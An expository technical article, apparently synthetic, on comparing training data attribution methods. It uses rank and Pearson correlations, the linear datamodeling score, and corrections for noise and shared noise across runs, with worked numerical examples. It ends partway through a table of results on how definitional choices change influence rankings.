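# Rank correlation and counterfactual agreement as measures for comparing data attribution methods across models

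## Attribution scores and two ways to compare scorers

Training data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples the model learned from. Researchers use it to explain individual predictions, find mislabelled examples and choose training data. There are many attribution methods, and two methods applied to the same model often identify different examples as important.

Researchers compare data attribution methods in two main ways. They can check whether two methods rank the training examples similarly, which requires only the scores. They can also retrain the model on different subsets of its data and check whether a method predicted the new outputs, which requires a lot of computation. A good result on one check does not guarantee a good result on the other.

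### The table of scores

The training set is the fixed list of examples the model learned from. The target example, which many papers call the query, is the input whose output someone wants to trace back to training examples. It usually comes from a held-out test set, although *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) also allows synthetic inputs and members of the training set. The output has to be a single number, such as the loss (how badly the model did) or the margin (the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer).

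An attribution score is a number that measures how much one training example affects a model's output on one target. A scorer is an attribution method applied to a particular model. Separating the scorer from the method is useful because the same method gives different scores on different models, and usually on two training runs of the same model.

A scorer's results form a table with one row per target and one column per training example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, a full table holds 500 million scores. Here is a small example for two invented scorers, A and B, with three targets and three training examples.

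| Target | A: example 1 | A: example 2 | A: example 3 | B: example 1 | B: example 2 | B: example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 6 | 24 | −6 |
| Target 2 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 10 | −4 |
| Target 3 | 3 | 7 | −3 | 3 | 7 | −3 |

In this table, a positive score means that the training example pushes the output up. Published sign conventions vary. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain that a positive influence on the loss marks a harmful example, because giving that example more weight increases the target's loss. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) give positive scores to examples that reduce the loss. Correlating scores from these two conventions without flipping one sign will make scorers that agree appear to disagree strongly.

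Researchers must also choose between ranking by signed score, which puts the most helpful examples first and the most harmful last, and ranking by absolute size, which puts both kinds at the top. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that both are legitimate for gradient-based methods. They rank by signed score because this is closer to what a similarity search returns.

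### What the methods compute

The most literal method is leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one training example, trains the model again, and records how the output on the target changes. This requires a training run for every training example, so most other methods are meant to estimate a similar quantity with less computation.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. They estimate how the target's loss would change if one training example were given infinitesimally more weight during training. The score is −g(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(training example), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a large network, H is too big to invert, so EK-FAC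 approximates it layer by layer using small factors. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In comparisons of scorers, "EK-FAC" means influence functions computed with this approximation.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up how much the target's loss fell each time the training run used the example. The practical version takes the dot product of the example's and target's gradients at each of a few saved checkpoints, weights it by the learning rate, and sums the results. It doesn't use a Hessian. The software library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) also includes two simplifications: Grad-Dot, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint, and Grad-Cos, which also divides by the lengths of the gradients.

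TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation, compresses its gradients by random projection, and applies a known formula for logistic regression to the result. It then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically steady within each. SOURCE then uses a handful of checkpoints to estimate how removing an example would have changed the final model. It can therefore handle models that had not converged or were trained in several stages.

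Fitting datamodels takes a lot of compute. Ilyas and colleagues trained a very large number of models on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the output on one target from which training examples were present. The regression weights are the scores.

Similarity scores measure how close a training example is to the target, based on the model's hidden states, the vectors of a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. They don't estimate the effect of training.

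These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of a training set with duplicates. The leave-one-out effect of deleting one copy is close to zero because the other copy remains, but TracIn credits both copies with the loss reduction they produced during training. Two scorers may therefore have a low correlation because they measure different quantities, even if neither is wrong.

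### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Three correlation coefficients appear throughout this literature, all ranging from −1 to 1. Pearson's r is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks instead of the values. With n items and no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that are in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

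Suppose two scorers rate six training examples for one target. The first gives (5, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2) and the second gives (4, 5, 1, −1, 0, −2). The first scorer's ranks are 1 to 6 in order, and the second's are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. Four examples differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. Of the 15 pairs, 13 are in the same order and 2 are reversed, so Kendall's tau is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. Pearson's r is 0.908.

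The same data give a tau of 0.73 and a rho of 0.91, so a tau from one paper cannot be compared with a rho from another. Tau is the easiest to interpret because (1 + tau)/2 is the share of pairs on which the scorers agree, here (1 + 0.733)/2 = 0.867.

The gap between Pearson and the rank coefficients can be much wider. With the lists (100, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (100, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3), the scorers agree on one dominant example and reverse the order of the other five. Pearson's r is 0.997, Spearman's rho is −0.14 and Kendall's tau is −0.33. Grosse and colleagues found that influences in language models are also heavy-tailed, with a few very large values and a tail that roughly follows a power law. On such data, Pearson's r mostly reflects the extreme scores, while Spearman's rho gives equal weight to the many examples in the middle of the ranking, whose scores are close to zero and whose order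 may mean little. For this reason, Schoenegger and Roth also use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the two lists.

### Three correlations from one table

For a given correlation coefficient, two tables of scores can be correlated in three ways, and papers do not always make clear which one they report.

The within-target correlation compares one row from each table across training examples. Researchers usually then average the correlations over targets. Park and colleagues compare TRAK with fitted datamodels this way, and Schoenegger and Roth compute all their agreement measures this way. The within-target correlation suits the question "which training examples mattered for this output?"

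The across-target correlation takes the column for one training example from each table and correlates the two columns across targets. For a group of examples, it first sums the group's scores within each target. This correlation suits someone who is considering deleting a document or data source and wants to know which outputs would change most.

The pooled correlation throws all the cells together and computes one number.

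In the earlier table of scorers A and B, B's scores are A's multiplied by 6 for target 1, 2 for target 2 and 1 for target 3. Within every target the two scorers rank the training examples identically, so the average within-target Spearman correlation is 1. For training example 1, A's scores across the three targets are 1, 2 and 3 and B's are 6, 4 and 3, so the two scorers rank the targets in opposite orders. The same is true of the other two examples, so the across-target correlation is −1 for every training example. Pooling all nine cells gives a correlation of 0.80.

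Constants like these can arise from an ordinary choice of output. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on a target equals minus the gradient of the margin times the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Suppose A scores effects on the margin and B scores reductions in the loss, using the same influence function on the same model. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the wrong answer on three targets, B's rows are A's rows multiplied by those numbers. Both scorers are correct about their own output, but they disagree about which target the example affects most because a small shift in margin changes the loss a lot when the model is doing badly and very little when it is confident in the right answer.

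Pooling has a different problem. The covariance over all cells is the average covariance within targets plus the covariance between the two scorers' averages for each target. If both scorers give large scores to the same targets and small scores to the others, the second part can outweigh the first. Suppose there are two targets and three training examples. For one target, A gives 101, 102, 103 and B gives 103, 102, 101; for the other, A gives 1, 2, 3 and B gives 3, 2, 1. The scorers rank the training examples in opposite orders within each target. The pooled Pearson correlation is still above 0.999 and the pooled Spearman correlation is 0.54, only because both scorers give the first target larger numbers, so neither figure shows that the scorers disagree about which training examples matter.

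Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, retrained, and compared the measured effects with their datamodels' predictions. The Spearman correlations, pooled over all targets, group sizes and rules for choosing the groups, were 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. The predictions may well be excellent, and the correlations were higher still within a single selection rule. But removing 1,280 well-chosen images will normally change an output more than removing 10, and capturing this pattern raises a scorer's pooled correlation. The pooled figures are therefore not comparable with an average of within-target correlations.

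### Counterfactual outputs and the linear datamodeling score

None of the correlations between two scorers measures what the model would have done with other training data. Finding that out requires retraining it. A counterfactual output is the output on a target of a model retrained on a different subset of the training data. Counterfactual agreement is how well a scorer's predictions match such outputs. The outputs must come from subsets that were not used to fit the scorer. For example, Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) fit the subsets used in the regression well but predict outputs for new subsets poorly.

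The earliest tests removed one training example at a time. Koh and Liang took one misclassified handwritten digit, picked the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on it, deleted each in turn and compared the predicted change in loss with the actual change. The two matched closely for logistic regression. Deng and colleagues include a score of this type, the leave-one-out correlation, which uses Pearson's r. The approach is harder to use with neural networks, because deleting one example out of tens of thousands has a tiny effect that random variation between two training runs on identical data can easily hide.

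The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids this by changing a large part of the training set at once. Park and colleagues introduced it for attribution, building on the datamodels work, and it has become the standard measure of counterfactual agreement. The calculation has five steps.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Half the training set is a common choice.
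2. Train the model on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average the outputs on the target.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the scorer gives to the training examples in it. This sum is the scorer's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between the predictions and the averaged outputs.
5. Do this for every target and take the mean.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets and used 2,000 targets. They used the same 500 models for every target and every scorer under test. The averaging in step 2 reduces training noise, the variation from random initialisation and data order. Any remaining noise tends to pull the score towards zero, an effect known as attenuation.

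Step 3 assumes that effects add up. The effects predicted by influence functions do so by construction. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the estimated influence of a group on a test prediction or its loss is exactly the sum of its members' influences. Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive in this sense, explicitly or implicitly. True effects need not be additive, as the duplicates show, and a scorer can score lower on the LDS for that reason alone.

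This toy case reuses the six training examples from the worked example above. Scorer P gives them scores of (5, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2), and scorer Q gives them (4, 5, 1, −1, 0, −2). We draw four subsets of three examples each and retrain twice on each subset. The outputs are invented.

| Subset | P's sum | Q's sum | Outputs of the two retrained models | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.3, 1.7 | 2.0 |
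| Examples 1, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.7, 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Examples 2, 3, 6 | 2 | 4 | 1.4, 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Examples 3, 5, 6 | −2 | −1 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average outputs rank the subsets first, third, second and fourth, going down the table. Q's sums give the same ranking, so its Spearman correlation is 1. P's sums swap the two middle subsets, so Σd² = 2 and its correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With more targets, each scorer's LDS would be the average of its correlations across targets.

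An LDS of 1 means that the scorer ranked the subsets correctly for every target. A scorer that captures the model's loss perfectly has an LDS of 1, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) notes, but so can a scorer whose predictions are far from the right size. Koh and colleagues found a milder case of this with linear classifiers. The predicted and actual effects of removing groups had Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions tended to be too small, sometimes by a wide margin.

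The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation matters less for the LDS than for raw scores. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) computed the LDS both ways in 220 settings, and the results differed by at most about 0.02. They attribute this to the summed scores and the retrained outputs being close to jointly Gaussian. For jointly Gaussian variables with Pearson correlation r, Spearman's rho equals (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which is always near r.

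The LDS is also a within-target measure. Multiplying all of a scorer's scores for one target by a positive constant multiplies every subset's sum by the same constant, so the ranking of subsets doesn't change. Scorers A and B from the first table would get identical LDS values on any set of retrained models, even though they completely disagree about which target each training example affects most. Comparing scorers on that question requires correlating predicted and retrained outputs across targets.

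Rank correlation measures how closely two scorers agree, while counterfactual agreement measures how well a scorer predicts the results of retraining. The toy case shows that the two are only loosely related. P and Q have a Spearman correlation of 0.886 with each other regardless of what the retrained models output. If the four average outputs had come out in the opposite order (0.2, 1.3, 0.9, 2.0), P's LDS would have been −0.8 and Q's −1. Even two scorers that rank the training examples identically can have different LDS values. If P's score for example 2 were raised from 3 to 4.5, the ranking of the six training examples would not change, so the new scorer would have a rank correlation of 1 with the old one. But its sums for the two middle subsets would become 3 and 3.5, which is the right order, and its LDS with the original outputs would rise from 0.8 to 1. This is possible because rank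 correlation depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a sum over a subset also depends on the distances between them.

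## What theory says about agreement between noisy scorers

### From scores to subset predictions

Pearson's r, rather than Spearman's rho, links the two measures because subset sums depend on the distances between scores. The link is exact for additive scorers.

Suppose two additive scorers give n training examples the scores a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ for one target. For a random subset S of k examples, with all subsets of that size equally likely, let A(S) and B(S) be the sums of each scorer's scores over S. Across subsets, the correlation between A(S) and B(S) equals the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores, whatever the subset size.

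The proof uses two probabilities, which *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) gives for subsets of this kind. A subset contains a given example with probability k/n and two given examples with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 otherwise.

1. The variance of zᵢ is k/n − (k/n)², which equals k(n − k)/n².
2. The covariance of zᵢ and zⱼ is k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) − (k/n)², which equals −k(n − k)/(n²(n − 1)). It is negative because a subset of fixed size that contains one example has less room for another.
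3. Since A(S) = Σaᵢzᵢ and B(S) = Σbᵢzᵢ, their covariance is the sum of aᵢbⱼ times the covariance of zᵢ and zⱼ over all pairs, including i = j. Collecting terms gives k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)) × Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄), where ā and b̄ are the mean scores.
4. The variances of A(S) and B(S) have the same form and the same factor in front. The factor cancels in the correlation and leaves Pearson's r between the scores.

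The toy scorers P and Q, with scores of (5, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (4, 5, 1, −1, 0, −2), have a Pearson correlation of 0.908. Their sums therefore correlate at exactly 0.908 across the 20 possible subsets of three examples, and also across the 15 subsets of two. Comparing two additive scorers by their predictions for thousands of random subsets gives Pearson's r plus some sampling error.

This result depends on the fixed size. Some researchers instead include each example independently with a fixed probability. The covariances in step 2 are then zero, and the result is Σaᵢbᵢ/√(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²), the cosine similarity of the raw scores. For P and Q this is 0.923. Adding the same constant to all of a scorer's scores changes the cosine similarity but not Pearson's r.

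The same reasoning shows what the LDS measures. For one target, let F(S) be the expected output after retraining on S, and let L(S) be the additive prediction that fits F(S) best in the least-squares sense. What remains, F(S) − L(S), is uncorrelated with every additive prediction, since otherwise a better fit would exist. It follows that

corr(A, F) = corr(A, L) × corr(L, F).

The second factor is the same for every scorer, and is below 1 when training examples interact, as duplicates do. By the identity, the first factor is the Pearson correlation between the scorer's scores and the weights of the best additive predictor, which fitted datamodels estimate. If the best additive predictor correlates at 0.9 with the outputs and a scorer's scores correlate at 0.5 with that predictor's weights, the scorer's LDS for that target, computed with Pearson's r, is 0.45. Counterfactual agreement is therefore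 also an agreement between two lists of scores, and its maximum depends on how additive the model's behaviour is.

None of this covers what a scorer might capture about interactions between training examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different functions of the subset can have the same list of scores, so a test of the scores alone cannot distinguish them. For example, one function might output 1 when at least one of two training examples is present, and another only when both are. The two examples are interchangeable in each function, so splitting the credit equally gives each example a score of one half. But the functions make opposite predictions for a subset that contains just one of the examples.

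### When a few scores are large

Spearman's rho on the scores can be far from the agreement between subset predictions. The earlier lists (100, 3, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (100, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3) have a Pearson's r of 0.997 and a Spearman's rho of −0.14. When the scores are summed over each of the 20 subsets of three examples, the Pearson correlation of the sums is again 0.997, but the Spearman correlation is 0.52. Both scorers rank the ten subsets that contain the example scored 100 above the other ten, but within each group of ten their orders are nearly opposite.

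The gap can be wider with a realistic number of training examples. Suppose two scorers give identical scores to 100 of 10,000 examples, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Their scores for the other 9,900 are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Pearson's r is about 0.92, because the 100 large scores account for most of the variance. Spearman's rho is about 0.03, because 99% of the ranking is noise. Each scorer predicts the effect of training on a random half of the data by summing the scores in that half. These sums include about 50 of the large scores and are close to Gaussian, so the Spearman correlation between the two scorers' predictions is about 0.91. A researcher who compared only the rankings of training examples would conclude that the scorers have almost nothing in common, even though their predictions about retraining are nearly the same.

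Rho can also be high while r is low. If the scorers agreed exactly on the 9,900 small scores but gave independent values to the 100 large ones, rho would be about 0.97 and r about 0.08.

Grosse and colleagues found that influences in language models are heavy-tailed, so a low rho between two scorers on such a model is by itself weak evidence about whether their counterfactual predictions differ. Pearson's r measures agreement between those predictions more directly, though a handful of examples may largely determine its value.

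### How little equal accuracy says about agreement

Suppose retraining shows that two scorers are equally accurate. They can still disagree, and geometry sets the limits. Subtract the mean from each list of values and treat the list as an arrow with one coordinate per entry. Pearson's r is then the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, relates three such angles with the law of cosines for triangles on a sphere. If two scorers correlate with the truth at a and b, their correlation with each other is

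ab + e × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where e is the cosine of one of the triangle's angles. It is also the correlation between the two scorers' errors, meaning the parts of their predictions that remain after a linear fit to the truth. As e can be anything from −1 to 1, the mutual correlation lies within ab plus or minus the square root.

At an accuracy of 0.4 each, the range is 0.16 ± 0.84, or −0.68 to 1. At 0.9 each, it is 0.81 ± 0.19, or 0.62 to 1. When both accuracies equal a, the lower limit is 2a² − 1, and *when is correlation transitive* notes that this is positive only when a is above 1/√2, about 0.71. Some published LDS values are well below that, such as the 0.464 that Vary and colleagues report for an ensemble of ten EK-FAC runs on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Another scorer with the same LDS could make subset predictions that correlate with EK-FAC's at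 anything from −0.57 to 1.

Where two scorers fall in the range depends on how their errors correlate. If the errors are uncorrelated, the mutual correlation is ab, so two scorers with an accuracy of 0.4 would agree at 0.16. If they agreed at 0.6, the correlation between their errors would have to be (0.6 − 0.16)/0.84, or about 0.52. Errors pointing in random directions would be almost uncorrelated when there are thousands of training examples. But real attribution methods often use the same gradients and approximations, so there is no reason to expect their errors to point in random directions.

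Unequal accuracy also limits agreement from above. Scorers at 0.9 and 0.4 can correlate with each other at no more than 0.76.

These limits also apply to Spearman's rho, because rho is Pearson's r on ranks. They still hold after averaging over targets, since an average of valid correlation matrices is a valid correlation matrix. However, they require all three correlations to be across the same items. When a and b are LDS values, the items are training subsets, so the limits don't constrain Spearman's rho across training examples. In the 10,000-example case, suppose the true effects equal the scores for the 100 examples with large scores and are zero for the rest. Both scorers then correlate with the truth at 0.96, but the rho between their scores is still about 0.03.

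Two scorers that make the same errors can correlate at 0.95 with each other and at zero with the truth, so high agreement does not show that either is right. Agreement becomes informative once one scorer's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the truth, is known. If A has an accuracy of 0.9 and B correlates with A at 0.9, then B's accuracy is at least 0.62. If A has an accuracy of 0.1 and B correlates with A at 0.95, then B's accuracy is between −0.22 and 0.41.

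### Noise on both sides

So far each scorer has had one fixed list of scores, but in practice the list changes from run to run. Vary and colleagues name three sources of this scorer noise: the randomness of the trained model, the random projections in TRAK, and random sampling in EK-FAC. A scorer's expected score is the average over all possible runs, and the score from one run is the expected score plus noise.

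The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how such noise affects a correlation. Suppose two scorers' expected scores, X and Y, have a true correlation of ρ, and a researcher observes X + u and Y + v, where the noise terms u and v are independent of each other and of X and Y.

1. The covariance of the observed scores is the covariance of X and Y, because every term that contains u or v averages to zero.
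2. The variances do grow, to var(X) + var(u) and var(Y) + var(v).
3. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that is signal, so the reliability of the first scorer is rₓ = var(X)/(var(X) + var(u)), and likewise r_y for the second.
4. Dividing the unchanged covariance by the larger standard deviations gives: observed correlation = ρ × √(rₓ r_y).

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.30, or 0.44. At these reliabilities, two scorers with identical expected scores would correlate at only 0.55, so 0.44 is 80% of the maximum. More training examples or targets would make the estimate of 0.44 more precise without moving it towards 0.8.

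*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows the effect in real data from psychological tests. The researchers took pairs of measures with plenty of data, kept only enough data from each to reach a chosen reliability, and computed the correlation. They did this 1,000 times for each reliability level. When reliability was low, the average correlation was below the full-data value, although the people and the tests were the same.

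The formula also provides a way to measure reliability. For two independent runs of one scorer, ρ is 1 and both reliabilities are r, so the runs correlate at r. By the subset identity, their subset predictions also correlate at r. A sum of 25,000 scores is exactly as noisy, relative to its signal, as the individual scores, because the signal's differences between subsets average out in the same proportion as the noise.

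Noise in the retrained outputs attenuates the LDS in the same way. Vary and colleagues correct for this with the one-sided version of the formula.

### Averaging several runs

Averaging the scores of E independent runs leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by E. If one run has reliability r, the average has reliability

E × r/(1 + (E − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it. Here we apply it to the two scorers with a true correlation of 0.8.

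| Runs per scorer | Reliability of first scorer | Reliability of second scorer | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

With five runs each, the observed correlation is 0.69 instead of 0.44, so the larger ensembles seem to agree more even though the methods are the same.

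Unequal reliability can distort a comparison among several methods. Suppose two methods each have a true correlation of 0.8 with a third and a single-run reliability of 0.5, and the third has a reliability of 0.6. If a researcher averages ten runs of the first method but uses a single run of the second, their observed correlations with the third are 0.59 and 0.44. The first method appears more similar to the third only because its scores were averaged over more runs. A fair comparison would use equal reliabilities, which may require different numbers of runs.

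The formula assumes that the noise in each run is independent, but the members of an ensemble need not be strictly interchangeable. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that the reliability of a long test approaches 1 at the predicted rate even if its items measure different things, as long as the items are drawn at random from a pool and their errors are independent. Checkpoints from one training run fit these conditions poorly because they share an initialisation and much of their training history. Averaging them does not remove the noise they share, so the formula overstates the gain in reliability.

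### Noise that two scorers share

Attenuation makes scorers look less alike than they are, but shared noise can make them look more alike. If a researcher computes EK-FAC and TracIn scores from the same checkpoint, both methods use the gradients of the same parameters, so random variation from that training run can push both lists of scores in the same direction. Similarly, two sets of datamodels fitted to the outputs of the same retrained models share the training noise in those outputs.

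Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive the effect for laboratory measurements, where a mistake in preparing a sample can shift every substance measured in it. In terms of reliabilities, and with c for the correlation between the two scorers' noises, their result for additive noise becomes

observed correlation = ρ × √(rₓ r_y) + c × √((1 − rₓ)(1 − r_y)).

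When both reliabilities equal r, the observed correlation is a weighted average, r × ρ + (1 − r) × c. The less reliable the scorers are, the more it reflects their noise. The following table uses a reliability of 0.5 for both scorers. Its last column gives the estimate of ρ obtained by assuming independent noise and dividing the observed correlation by the reliability.

| True correlation | Correlation between noises | Observed correlation | Observed divided by 0.5 |
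|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Two scorers that share a checkpoint and have a true correlation of 0.2 can thus appear more alike than two scorers that have a true correlation of 0.8 but don't share a checkpoint. Saccenti and colleagues note that shared noise can make a negative correlation appear positive.

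When two scorers share noise, a larger ensemble can lower their observed correlation. If the two scorers in the table's last row both average over the same five checkpoints, their reliability rises to 0.83, but their observed correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.33. It continues to fall toward 0.2 as the ensemble grows.

One way to avoid shared noise is to compute the two scorers on different training runs. A researcher can correlate the first scorer on run 1 with the second on run 2, and vice versa, then compare the results with the correlations within each run. If the within-run correlation is 0.65 and the cross-run correlation is 0.40, shared noise accounts for the difference of 0.25. The same precaution applies to retraining tests. Vary and colleagues assume that the noise in the scores is independent of the noise in the retrained outputs, and note that experimenters can always ensure this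 by using different random seeds.

Whether checkpoint-specific agreement counts as noise depends on the question. Someone who wants to explain one deployed model may care about the quirks of its particular training run, and two scorers that both detect those quirks agree about a real property of that model. For a claim about two methods in general, the cross-run correlation is the right measure.

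### When dividing by reliability fails

Dividing the observed correlation by √(rₓ r_y) corrects for the attenuation and so estimates the true correlation. In the example, 0.44/0.55 gives 0.8. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of gene expression in yeast, shows how to do this with two repeats of each measurement. It takes the geometric mean of the four correlations between a repeat of one quantity and a repeat of the other. It then divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where each reliability is the correlation between the two repeats of the same quantity. If the four correlations are 0.42, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.43, and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.80. For scorers that share checkpoints, only pairs from different runs should go into the numerator.

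The corrected estimate becomes unstable when reliability is low. If both reliabilities are 0.1 and the true correlation is 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.08, and a measurement error of 0.03 changes the corrected value by 0.3. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation with values typical of psychological experiments on self-control. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ran from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% exceeded 1, the maximum possible correlation.

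A corrected correlation above 1 may be due to chance. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives the example of two questionnaires on self-concept that 488 schoolchildren filled in. The observed correlation was 0.57 and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.03. The 95% confidence set runs from 0.84 to 1, so the questionnaires may not measure the same thing. In another example, an observed correlation of 0.20 with reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each estimated from 100 observations, gives a set from −0.16 to 0.996, which is so wide that we learn almost nothing about the true correlation.

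Moss also tested an older type of interval that treats the reliabilities as exactly known. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true value 82% of the time on average instead of the intended 95%. Attribution studies usually have far more training examples than psychologists have participants, but they often have few independent runs. A reliability based on two runs may be a poor estimate however many examples it uses.

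Shared noise can also push the corrected value above 1, as in the last column of the table, and in that case more data would not bring it down. Capping the estimate at 1 hides the problem. Shared noise is harder to spot when the corrected value is plausible, such as the 0.70 in the table for scorers whose true correlation is 0.2.

Even a perfect correction for noise recovers only the correlation between expected scores. It does not remove errors that a scorer repeats on every run. For example, a similarity score from a fixed text-embedding model has no run-to-run noise, so its reliability is 1 and the correction leaves any errors it makes unchanged.

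All of these formulas are exact for Pearson's r and approximate for ranks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives the same caveat for its own corrected Spearman correlations. The approximation is good for Gaussian scores. In the example with a true Pearson correlation of 0.8, the true Spearman correlation is 0.786, and applying the correction entirely with Spearman correlations gives 0.796. The approximation can be poor for heavy-tailed scores. If the two lists in the 10,000-example case came from two runs of one scorer, its reliability would be 0.92 by Pearson and 0.03 by Spearman. Correcting a Spearman correlation with the Pearson figure would leave nearly all the attenuation in place, and correcting it with the Spearman figure would mean dividing by a number close to zero.

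## Controlled tests of why accurate scorers disagree

Averaging over many runs removes most of the noise from a comparison, but two scorers may still rank the training examples differently. One may be a poor approximation, or they may estimate different quantities. Researchers can't tell which from the correlation between the scores, so they need a model simple enough that they can compute the true effect of each training example.

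### Three choices that define influence

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the influence of a training example has no definite value until a researcher chooses:

- the behaviour, meaning the number measured on the target, such as the loss or the margin
- the intervention, meaning the change to the training data, such as deleting the example or giving it more weight
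- the training process that follows, such as one gradient step or retraining to convergence.

They call a set of these choices a specification. Approximation error is the gap between a method's estimate and the exact effect under the same specification.

Common methods imply different specifications. Grad-Dot corresponds to giving a training example more weight and taking one gradient step. Influence functions correspond to giving it infinitesimally more weight and then re-optimising the model. Similarity scores can also imply a specification. If one gradient step raises a linear output on the training example, whatever its label, the same output on the target changes by an amount exactly proportional to the dot product of the two examples' hidden-state vectors. Few people want to know this change, however.

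### How much the exact rankings differ

Li and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This model has a single best solution, so there is no training noise and they could compute effects almost exactly. Each run used 20,000 training images. For each of 1,000 targets, they ranked 1,000 candidate training images and computed Kendall's tau, then averaged the results over targets and three random draws of the data. To check a model without a single best solution, they repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, 10,000 training images and 500 candidates.

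In the results table, the overlap column shows the fraction of the top 5% of candidates that the two rankings share, which would be about 0.05 by chance.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Tau, FashionMNIST | Top-5% overlap, FashionMNIST | Tau, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
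| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.058 |

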